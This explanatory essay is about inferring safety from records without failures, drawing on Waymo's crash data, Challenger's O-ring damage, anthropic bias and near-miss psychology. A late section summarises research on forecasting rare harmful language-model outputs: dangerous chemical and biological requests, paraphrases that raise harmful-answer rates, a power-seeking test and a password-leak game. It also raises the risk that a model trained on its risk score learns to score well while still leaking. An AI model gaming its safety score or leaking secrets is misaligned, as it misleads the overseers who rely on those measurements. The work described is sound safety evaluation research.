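The failure rate can change even if the machine and its operators stay the same. Suppose a delivery drone fails on 1 in 10,000 flights in calm weather and on 1 in 10 in strong wind. Over 99 calm flights and one windy flight, it has an 89% chance of completing all 100. Its owner then moves it to a coast where half the days are windy, so the chance that the next flight fails is now about 5%.

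Only one of the owner's 100 successes is evidence about wind. After a single success, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, so the record in wind rules out almost nothing. Challenger's last launch was also outside the shuttle's record, because it was much colder than any launch before it.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has a far larger record with similar gaps. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares their crashes with the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By that comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (roughly 180 against an expected 1,020) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death (about 3 against an expected 58).

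These are the company's own figures, but an independent study also found that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. The evidence on injuries is strong for the city streets where the cars have been driving.

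Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths alone. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference. By the rule of three, even zero fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would rule out only rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for American drivers. Waymo points to other evidence, including a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like the bench tests of damaged O-rings, this is useful evidence from outside the operating record, but its value depends on how closely the simulation matches a real road.

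The evidence is also weaker when the record is split by city. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars drove 67.1 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury. Human drivers would have had about ten over that distance, and a fleet as dangerous as they are would have had less than 1 chance in 10,000 of having none. In the Atlanta area the cars also had no such crash, but they drove only 8.6 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about two. Such a fleet would have had about a 15% chance of having none there.

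The case for Atlanta therefore relies on data from the other cities, which assumes that driving in Atlanta is much like driving in Phoenix or San Francisco. That seems reasonable for most everyday hazards but less so for snow, since Waymo acknowledges that its data include no appreciable snowfall. All 271.3 million miles come from five urban areas, while the company now operates in 15 cities, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars behind the data drove only on urban roads mapped in advance.

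The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. The company had tested on freeways for years, but it opened freeway rides to the public in California only in November 2025. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* describes 13 freeway incidents that followed in 2026. In six of them, in Phoenix, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. In San Francisco, seven cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane, because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

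Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled the software in June. The recall notice from NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, is titled *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). It covers 3,871 driving systems and warns that a car might enter a closed work zone and continue at speed. Waymo began restoring freeway rides in late July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company then paused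 driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

Nobody was hurt in any of these incidents, and no car hit anything, so Waymo's injury record still supports the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers on city streets. But the regulator was asking about closed work zones. A car that has driven a million miles but met only 20 of these zones has made only 20 attempts at handling one. Even if it handled all 20 correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there would be about 14%.

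Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so the technology on the road today may differ from what drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo responds that most of its miles are recent, that safety researchers often pool different versions of a technology, and that dividing the data by release would leave too little for each release to compare. It also says that it does not rely on the pooled record to approve a new release, which must first pass a separate evaluation.

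Pooling is a fair way to find out whether Waymo's cars have reduced injuries so far. Predicting how the next release will perform also requires assuming that the evaluation will catch any serious new fault. The good record on city streets gives that assumption some support, but the work-zone incidents count against it, especially those in November, which came after Waymo had acted to correct the same problem.

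An AI agent's record is evidence about the model version, tools and tasks that produced it. Suppose a company's agent answers 3,000 customer questions without revealing private data. By the rule of three, its leak rate on such questions is probably below 1 in 1,000. The company then moves to a newer model, connects it to the payment system and asks it to issue refunds. The agent has no record on refunds. The 3,000 answers are evidence about leaks only to the extent that the new model resembles the old one, and a model that is better on average can still fail on a request its predecessor handled well. If staff checked every answer before it went out, the record reflects their checks as well as the agent's behavior.

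### Failures that remove the record or the observer

People could see and count the failures in the examples so far, but sometimes a failure destroys the record or the person who would have kept it.

Suppose 1,000 operators each plan ten attempts, and each attempt carries a 1 in 6 chance of a fatal failure. About 162 operators survive all ten. A researcher who can find only the survivors will count 1,620 attempts and no failures. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 0.19% on the failure rate, which is about a ninetieth of the true rate. If the researcher could also trace the other 838 operators, the count would be about 5,030 attempts and 838 failures, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 6.

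Survivors' records are sometimes informative. If half of the operators had instead faced risks of 1 in 100, about 452 of that half would have survived, along with 81 from the more dangerous half. A survivor picked at random would then have an 85% chance of belonging to the safer half.

The way a record is selected also affects its value as evidence. Suppose all 1,000 operators face the same risk, and a buyer wants to know whether it is 1 in 6 or 1 in 100. If the buyer chooses one operator in advance and watches ten successes, that result favours the lower risk by 5.6 to 1. If a salesman searches the 1,000 afterwards and presents one clean record, the buyer learns nothing about the risk, because the salesman could have found a clean record in either case.

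A catastrophe that kills everybody is the extreme case, because it leaves no one to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that we therefore systematically underestimate how often natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars happen. Scientists estimate these rates from past events, but people can exist only on a planet whose past allowed them to evolve, so the worst events are bound to be under-represented in any history they can study. The "shadow" is the set of possible histories that would have left nobody to observe them.

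Ćirković had earlier illustrated the effect with a simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Suppose each of 1,000 planets has a 50% chance of being struck by a catastrophe, and observers like us have a 10% chance of still appearing on a planet that is struck. The catastrophe strikes 500 planets, and observers appear on 50 of those and on all 500 that escaped. Of the 550 planets with observers, only 50, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who took that 9% for the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

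If a catastrophe has probability P and observers survive it with probability Q, the share of surviving observers who find one in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Dividing P by that share gives (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which Ćirković calls the anthropic overconfidence parameter. When observers always survive, Q and the parameter both equal 1, and there is no bias. As Q approaches zero, the parameter grows without limit. The past is therefore a reasonable guide to the frequency of moderate disasters, but it badly understates the frequency of disasters that observers are unlikely to survive.

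The arithmetic is correct for observers who ignore the selection effect, but observers who knew Q could correct for it. In the example, the odds that a planet with observers has had a catastrophe are 1 to 10. Dividing by a Q of 0.1 gives even odds, which matches the true probability of 50%. The correction fails when Q is zero, because then all observers find a clean record whatever the risk. Q is also hard to know in practice. A much-discussed but speculative theory holds that the Toba eruption in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. If that happened, nobody knows how likely they were to recover.

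A deeper objection concerns whether our own existence counts as evidence. If we take our existence as given, a past without a fatal catastrophe was certain at any level of risk, so it cannot favour a low risk over a high one. If our existence is itself evidence, long survival supports a low risk in the ordinary way, because a low risk made our existence more likely, and the anthropic shadow largely disappears. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) examines the same choice in the debate over whether the existence of life supports the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. It accepts that there is a selection effect but denies that this settles the matter, and acknowledges that its own argument depends on treating life's existence as evidence.

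The case of the player with two revolvers gives some support to this objection. He could never have observed his own death, yet after ten harmless shots, with the cylinder spun before each one, he is right to think he probably has the empty gun. A friend watching from a safe distance would reach the same conclusion from the same facts, and it would be odd if the two had to disagree.

But the player existed before the first shot and could have made a prediction about it. No one existed to make a prediction before the ancient impacts that shaped human evolution. And if there are very many planets, observers will exist somewhere at almost any level of risk, so their existence is as uninformative as the salesman's clean record. The objection is therefore more convincing for dangers humanity has faced since people began to keep track of them than for those in the distant past.

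Some evidence avoids the problem, such as craters on the Moon, which record impacts whether or not anyone on Earth would have survived them. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) uses the age of the Earth to avoid the bias when estimating how often catastrophes destroy a whole planet or more. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before something destroyed their region of space. The Earth formed fairly late, so the paper sets an upper limit of about one such catastrophe in a billion years.

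## Is a near miss evidence of safety or of danger?

The calculations so far used only whether each attempt succeeded or failed. The crews who took apart the shuttle's boosters could also see how far hot gas had got into the joints. Once the damage they found is counted, the same flights that slightly favoured NASA management's estimate of the risk become strong evidence against it.

### The same flights, scored two ways

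In a simple example, a booster joint is either sound or flawed. A sound joint shows damage on 2% of flights and destroys the shuttle on one flight in 100,000, while a flawed joint shows damage on 30% of flights and destroys the shuttle on one in 50. These numbers are illustrative, though the loss rates roughly match the rival estimates of shuttle risk.

From the chances worked out earlier for these loss rates, the 24 safe returns favour the sound joint by about 1.6 to 1.

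One pair of boosters sank, so crews could inspect those from only 23 of those flights. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the National Academies' post-accident review of NASA's risk management, includes a table showing that gas had damaged the joints between booster segments on 7 of the 23. Damage is 15 times as likely on a flight with a flawed joint as on one with a sound joint (30% against 2%), so each damaged flight multiplies the odds of a flaw by 15. An undamaged flight is 1.4 times as likely with a sound joint (98% against 70%), so each one divides the odds by 1.4. Together, the 7 damaged and 16 undamaged flights favour a flawed joint by about 780,000 to 1, and the 24 safe returns only reduce this to about 480,000 to 1. Someone who started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a sound joint should have ended at nearly 500 to 1 against it.

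The exact count of damaged flights matters less than it might seem. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* points out that published versions of the data differ, apparently because they count slightly different things. One of the seven flights showed only signs of heat on a ring, and excluding it lowers the ratio to about 23,000 to 1, which is still overwhelming. Including the nozzle joints would raise the number of damaged flights from 7 to 14.

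The assumed damage rate for a sound joint matters more. If a sound joint showed harmless damage on 10% of flights instead of 2%, the ratio would fall to about 24 to 1. But the designers had expected no damage, so 2% already allows for more than they expected.

A better objection is that by 1985 the engineers at NASA and Thiokol thought the joint was tolerant rather than sound. A tolerant joint is a third kind, which is often damaged but hardly ever fails.

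| Kind of joint | Flights with damage | Flights lost | Support from 24 safe returns | Support from damage on 7 of 23 flights | Combined support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed | 30% | 1 in 50 | 0.62 | 780,000 | 480,000 |
| Tolerant | 30% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 780,000 | 780,000 |

The last three columns show how well each kind of joint accounts for the evidence, with the sound joint set at 1. The damage doesn't distinguish a flawed joint from a tolerant one, because both show it equally often, and the safe returns slightly favour the tolerant one. The damage did rule out the sound joint NASA thought it had. The case for flying then depended on whether the joint could withstand such damage almost every time, and 24 safe returns were far too few to show that. Showing it required evidence about the steps that lead from a damaged ring to a lost vehicle.

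### What the damage showed before the launch

For a joint to fail in the way the analysts considered, hot gas had to erode the primary ring, blow past it, erode the backup ring and finally cause the backup to fail. By January 1986, every step except the last had happened on at least one flight. An analyst could therefore estimate the probability of most of the steps using only flights that had returned.

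The National Academies appendix worked through this for a launch at 31°F, as an illustration of the method. It modelled p, the chance that gas erodes the primary ring in a given joint, with a logistic regression, a standard way of relating a probability to measured conditions:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 7.8 − 0.17t + 0.0024s

Here t is the joint's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and s is the air pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi), that technicians used to check the joint for leaks. Each one-degree drop in temperature raises the odds of erosion by about 19%. The effect of pressure was too small to distinguish from zero. At 31°F, with the 200 psi used on recent flights, the chance of erosion comes to 95% per joint.

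Gas had blown past 7 of the 24 eroded primary rings, or 29%. In the joints between segments, blow-by was about 20 times as common with eroded rings as with intact ones, which suggests that erosion helped cause it. In two of the seven joints with both erosion and blow-by, again 29%, gas then damaged the backup ring. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 7.9% per joint that gas would damage the backup ring on a launch that cold.

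No backup ring had ever failed in flight, so the analysts treated the chance that a damaged backup would fail as an unknown. If a damaged backup fails a quarter of the time, the chance of losing at least one of the shuttle's six such joints is about 11%. Even if a damaged backup failed only once in 100 times, the risk would be about 1 in 210, nearly 500 times the 1 in 100,000 that managers quoted.

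Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis of the same 23 flights in 1989, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They fitted logistic regressions and found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting until the joints had warmed to 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

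These estimates are rough. The coldest earlier flight was at 53°F, so the model extrapolates 22 degrees beyond any flight. In the National Academies analysis, the 90% interval for the chance of erosion at 31°F runs from about 50% to nearly 100%. The interval for losing a joint, if the backup fails a quarter of the time, runs from 1% to 12%. Jackson reanalysed the data for 36°F, the temperature on the pad that morning, and found a 95% interval of 13% to 97% for the chance that any one ring would suffer damage. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley expressed their uncertainty as a range of possible failure probabilities at 31°F, with a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%.

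The analysts also knew which joint had failed, while an engineer in 1985 had many other troublesome parts to worry about. But their analysis used only data that existed before the launch. The uncertainty in their estimate does little to support the managers' figure, because even a risk of 1% would have been 1,000 times what the managers claimed.

Comparing the flights with and without damage would have helped on the night before the launch. The engineers had plotted damage against temperature for the teleconference, but *Case study*, a chapter on Challenger in an online statistics textbook, recounts that they left out the undamaged flights, thinking these had nothing to add. The seven damaged flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear trend, so Marshall's managers could answer the argument about cold by pointing to blow-by at 75°F. Including the undamaged flights shows that all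 four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have been among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times.

### When a near miss shows that a barrier works

Engineers build in layers of protection because they expect some of them to fail. If a backup seal holds when the main seal leaks, the design has worked as intended, and without such incidents engineers would have little direct evidence that the backup works. NASA's managers and Thiokol reasoned this way. The National Academies appendix notes that they kept treating the joint as having a working backup, despite its official reclassification, because on some flights the primary ring had failed and the secondary had sealed as designed.

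The same idea applies to training self-driving cars. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self driving cars near miss driving data can expedite AV algorithm training* (2026), the engineer Henry Liu and his colleagues found that training works better with both crashes and near misses than with crashes alone. A crash shows the software what to avoid, and a near miss can also show it a manoeuvre that prevented a crash.

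So the managers' argument had some merit, but its strength depends on what would have happened if the barrier had been useless. Suppose two airliners are about to collide, an alarm sounds in both cockpits, one crew climbs, the other descends, and they pass safely. They would have collided without the alarm, so this was a real test of it. Now suppose the same aircraft pass 100 metres apart in cloud and no alarm sounds. Again nobody is hurt, but the alarm did nothing, and the incident is evidence that it doesn't work.

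An engineer should credit a barrier with an escape only if they can say in advance what the barrier would do and show that the event would probably have ended in disaster without it. The barrier should also have had enough margin to work under somewhat worse uncontrolled conditions, such as timing or temperature; otherwise, the escape was mostly luck.

The backup O-ring does reasonably well on the first two points. It was there to stop gas that got past the primary ring, and it held when gas reached it. But this had happened only twice, so the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 78%. Two successes in two trials are about four times as likely with a backup that works 99% of the time as with one that works half the time. That is some evidence, but according to the National Academies appendix, it is far weaker than 1,000 successes without a failure.

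The backup's success also depended on timing. A chart from before the accident rated the chance that the backup would fail once gas had eaten through the primary ring as low in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, medium up to 330 milliseconds and high after that. Nobody controlled when the gas would get through. In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer worried that the damage seen in a nozzle joint that April could also occur in a joint between segments, where he thought the backup's success would be a "jump ball".

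On the April flight, gas had eaten 0.171 inch into the primary ring of that nozzle joint. In experiments, a ring eroded by 0.15 inch could no longer seal. The damage also exceeded 0.090 inch, the worst possible erosion according to the calculation Marshall's review board had relied on in 1984. Engineers could no longer count on whatever had kept earlier damage shallow.

A near miss is usually evidence of both safety, because the safeguard held, and danger, because the safeguard was needed. Suppose engineers expect gas to reach a backup seal on 1 flight in 1,000, and expect the backup to fail 1 time in 100 when it does. They therefore put the risk of disaster at 1 in 100,000 flights. In the next 24 flights, gas reaches the backup twice, and it holds both times. They should now estimate that gas reaches the backup on roughly 1 flight in 12. Even if the two successes persuade them that the backup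 fails only 1 time in 200, half as often as they had thought, the estimated risk of disaster is now about 1 in 2,400 flights, some 40 times higher than before.

A near miss can also be evidence of safety. If a city that floods every few years builds a storm barrier, and the barrier holds back a large surge a year later, the residents can reasonably feel safer. They already knew that surges were common, so they have learned little about the threat, but they have seen the barrier pass its first real test. A near miss is more worrying the less people expected the hazard to occur at all, as with the O-rings.

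Some industries now collect near misses as evidence of danger. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes such systems in aviation, nuclear power and chemical manufacturing, where accidents are too rare to supply much data. NASA later developed its own process for the shuttle. Maggio, Groen and colleagues explain in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process* that risk models often rely on historical or generic failure statistics, whereas anomalies show which failure mechanisms are at work in the actual system.

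### How people read near misses

Experiments suggest that people tend to see a near miss only as good news. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, proposed that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes. They asked people to judge managers whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. People rated the managers with near misses as highly as the successful ones, and higher than those who had failed, although much of the difference in outcomes was due to luck.

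In a second experiment, students ran a simulated Mars rover for payoffs that depended on how they ran it. Each day they decided whether to operate it and risk damaging its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on failures, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group underestimated the chance of failure and made riskier choices than the others.

The participants already had figures for the risk from the stated failure data, so news of a few lucky escapes gave them little reason to lower their estimate.

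Later studies examined natural disasters. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes one in which members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters decided how much flood insurance to buy. Those who had experienced a near miss bought less than those who had not, and sometimes none. People who had earlier escaped by chance also said they were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. The experts made the same mistake as the public. Robin Dillon, the lead author, suggested that people may accept that chance saved them and still come to see the good outcome as more certain.

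This evidence is harder to interpret than the rover experiment. A house that has stayed dry through several floods may stand on higher ground than its neighbours, and its owner may be right to worry less. Relaxing is an error only if the house was spared by something that won't repeat, such as a storm that happened to weaken at the last moment. The studies also used imagined storms and insurance, and people may choose differently when their own homes are at risk.

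Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss on later decisions depends on how people describe the event to themselves. They tested decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling, with participants of varying expertise. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened did not, and were more willing to protect themselves.

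In an article for PreventionWeb, the researchers call these two kinds "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and note that almost any near miss can be interpreted as either. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city and leaves it unharmed, residents can conclude that the city is safe or that it was lucky. Visible harm nearby makes it easier to conclude that the city was lucky.

In 1985, Thiokol's managers and its engineer looked at the same flights. The managers saw a backup that had sealed as designed, while the engineer saw one that could have either sealed or failed. Changing the description can make people more careful, but it adds no evidence about the joint. Someone who sees every escape as a near disaster will sometimes pay for unnecessary protection. The measured recovery of the backup ring and the depth of the erosion were better guides to the risk than either description.

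### Near misses in language models

An AI company faces a similar problem before it releases a language model. It may test the model on 1,000 dangerous requests and get no harmful answers, but the public may then send the model billions of requests.

The test can also reveal how close a model came to giving a harmful answer. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and give a harmful answer to the same request another time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given request gets the harmful answer its *elicitation probability*. Two refusals both count as successes in a clean record, even if one request would have got a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the other once in a billion, but the first came closer to a failure.

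With 1,000 test requests, the researchers take the ten that came closest, meaning those with the highest elicitation probabilities, and measure how the probability rises from the tenth highest to the highest. They assume this pattern continues for larger numbers of requests. In their formula, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant fraction each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

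The risk can rise quickly with the number of requests. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The company can forecast this even though its model has not yet given a harmful answer.

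To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write as many as 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models from 2024 and their untuned base versions, they used small samples of these requests to forecast the worst request in much larger samples. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

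In a safety test, the dangerous errors are forecasts that are too low. The method forecast too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests rather than only the worst ten. It also worked fairly well on milder questions, such as whether some instruction from a business customer would lead the model to choose a power-seeking option in a multiple-choice test.

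In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to each request takes a lot of computation. But a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller trial with real sampled answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

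Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities directly. They altered a copy of the model so that it often gave harmful answers, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

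Their measurements also show that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They tested each model's most likely answer to each of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, and Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

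An elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording of a request, and rewording the request can change it enormously. In one case, an ordinary paraphrase that wasn't meant to trick the model raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues could still forecast the worst case in a large set of requests from a smaller set, but they drew both sets from the same 309 requests, each paraphrased 25 times. Nearly every request in the larger set therefore had a similar wording in the smaller one, which made the forecast easier than it would be in practice.

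Another method uses near misses to estimate the probability of rarer, more severe events. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to estimate how often a model produces absurdly long or repetitive output. The method finds the worst tenth, say, of the responses to a random set of prompts, generates new prompts close to the ones that caused them, finds the worst tenth of the new responses, and repeats this until it reaches the chosen severity. Three steps would reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method needs only the model's responses, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But it draws its prompts from an artificial distribution, so the result is useful for comparing models but does not measure how often real users will see the problem.

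In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take the opposite approach. They replay the openings of real past conversations and let the new model write the next reply. The requests are therefore realistic, but Eshra and colleagues point out that the method becomes less precise when failures are very rare, because it counts them directly.

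The most serious problem for forecasts from near misses is that the test may leave out the kind of request that causes the worst failures. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test requests and the later ones came from the same source, and did not study what happens when users change their behaviour. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even if the source stays the same. If 1 request in 300 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 44 requests will probably contain none, while a deployment of 891 will almost certainly contain at least one. The highest scores in the test then come only from ordinary requests. Similarly, the O-ring data contained no launch below 53°F.

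The forecast was also tested on prompts from real chatbot users that had been marked as toxic. Each prompt's score was the chance that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Schwarzer and Niekum respond by changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a collection of requests into a small test and a large simulated deployment, use the test to forecast the worst case in the deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A gentler version, meant to change the model as little as possible, cut the squared error by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts.

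Training a model on its own risk score could also make the score unreliable, since the model might learn to score well without becoming safer. The password score, for instance, measured only the first word of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by reading longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, often after the first word, and the trained model leaked it in none.

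## Do people and language models underrate rare failures when they learn from outcomes?

A person can learn about a risk from a stated number or from a run of outcomes. In 2004, parents who looked up the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough could read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. A doctor who has given that vaccine to 500 children has a 96% chance of having seen no seizures afterwards. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues suggest in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) that this difference is one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccination, even when both have accurate information.

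Psychologists distinguish *decisions from experience*, in which people have seen past outcomes but don't know the probabilities, from *decisions from description*, in which they are told the odds. A manager who has only a list of past launches is deciding from experience. The best-known finding about such decisions is the *underweighting of rare events*, in which people choose as if a rare outcome were less likely than it is. People who are told the odds tend to give rare outcomes too much weight instead.

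### From stated odds to seen outcomes

In *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions* (Barron and Erev, 2003), people chose hundreds of times between two unmarked buttons and saw the payoff after each press. In one problem, the first button always paid 3. The second paid 4 on 80% of presses and nothing on the rest, an average of 3.2. People chose the second button 63% of the time. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had earlier described a gamble with the same odds in words, and only 20% of people took it.

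The two experiments also differed in the number of choices, since the button-pressers made many instead of one. Hertwig and colleagues removed that difference. They gave six problems to 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa. Half read the odds. The other half pressed the buttons as often as they liked without winning or losing anything, then made a single choice for real money.

One of the problems closely resembles a safety decision. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which loses slightly more on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people underweight rare outcomes when they learn from experience. Only one of the six differences was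 small enough to be due to chance.

People can underrate rare failures even when they know the odds. In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev reports an experiment in which people read that they could lose 1 for certain or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They chose 25 times and saw no results for the first few rounds. They took the gamble in 49% of choices before any results appeared and in 65% after five rounds of results. Erev describes the attitude they drifted into as "it won't happen to me", but they already knew the odds, so a few harmless rounds gave them no reason to change their minds.

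### Missing the rare event, and discounting it

Part of the explanation is that a rare event often doesn't occur in a short series of attempts. If the event has a 10% chance of occurring on each attempt, there is a 59% chance that it won't occur in five attempts. At 5%, a person who makes 13 or fewer attempts will probably never see it, and at 1%, neither will a person who makes 68 or fewer.

People who can sample freely tend to stop early. The students in the 2004 study pressed the two buttons a median of 15 times in total, or about seven times each. As a result, 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its true probability would predict. *Description- versus experience-based choice* gives medians of 11 to 33 samples for experiments of this type.

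Samples can mislead even when they include the event, because the counts are skewed. Suppose 1,000 people each make 20 draws from a gamble with a 10% chance of loss. They should see two losses on average. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that 285 will see exactly two, 323 will see more, and 392 will see one or none.

The students' choices followed what they had seen. Of the 25 who sampled the 10% chance of losing 32, 12 saw the loss less often than expected, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Those 12 may have weighed their evidence well, since someone who has pressed a button seven times without a loss has little reason to think a loss of 32 is possible.

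Critics argued that poor samples might explain the whole effect, without any psychological error. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, tested that by giving people complete samples. They recruited 121 students in Boston. Some drew all 100 balls from each of two boxes, one at a time, with paper and pencil to keep count, while others read the odds. The experimenters then refilled the boxes, and the students chose one for a single draw that paid real money. The riskier box offered a 10% or 20% chance of a large prize. Among the students who had drawn the balls, 38% chose it, compared with 56% of those who had read the odds. The rare event here was a win, so underweighting it made the gamble less attractive.

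A second experiment used a rare loss. For 100 rounds, 24 students chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20, which is also an average loss of 3. They saw the results of both options after each round, and the sequence contained exactly 15 large losses. The students took the risk in 74% of rounds overall and 80% in the second half.

During that second half they also had to estimate the chance of a large loss in the next round. Their average estimate was 27%, although losses had occurred in only about 16% of rounds so far. At 27%, the risky button would have lost an average of 5.4 a round, compared with 3 for the safe one. The students overestimated the risk but still kept choosing the risky button. Barron and Ursino say they have no clear explanation for this. If the result holds more widely, a manager could give a realistic estimate of an operation's risk and still act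 as if the risk were negligible.

Twenty-four students is a small sample, however, and the two buttons had the same expected payoff, so choosing the risky one was not a mistake by that measure. Some students may have disliked a certain loss. The wider evidence is also mixed. When Barron and Ursino reanalysed the 2003 data and kept only people who had seen the rare event about as often as its probability implied, most still chose as if they underweighted it, though in two of the six problems they did noticeably better than the full group. They also cite one study in which the effect vanished when people watched the samples passively, and another that found strong underweighting only when people chose repeatedly. The case for a psychological error is therefore weaker than the case for small samples as a cause, which follows from arithmetic alone.

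The leading explanation for the psychological part is that people consult only a few past cases, however many they have seen. Erev argues that they look for earlier moments that resemble the present one, rather than just remembering the latest ones. If a button has paid the sequence −1, −1, −1, +2 three times and has then paid −1 three more times, most people expect +2 next, even though the button has lost money overall. Erev also describes experiments in which the reaction to a rare, extreme outcome was weakest three rounds afterwards and strongest 11 to 16 rounds afterwards, which simple forgetting cannot explain.

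Few earlier moments resemble the period just after a rare loss. In one of Erev's examples, a person at round 64 of a game would have about 44 comparable rounds to draw on if no loss had happened recently, but fewer than five if one had. Relying on close matches makes sense when conditions change, but a person who does so under stable conditions ignores most of the record.

### The hot stove effect

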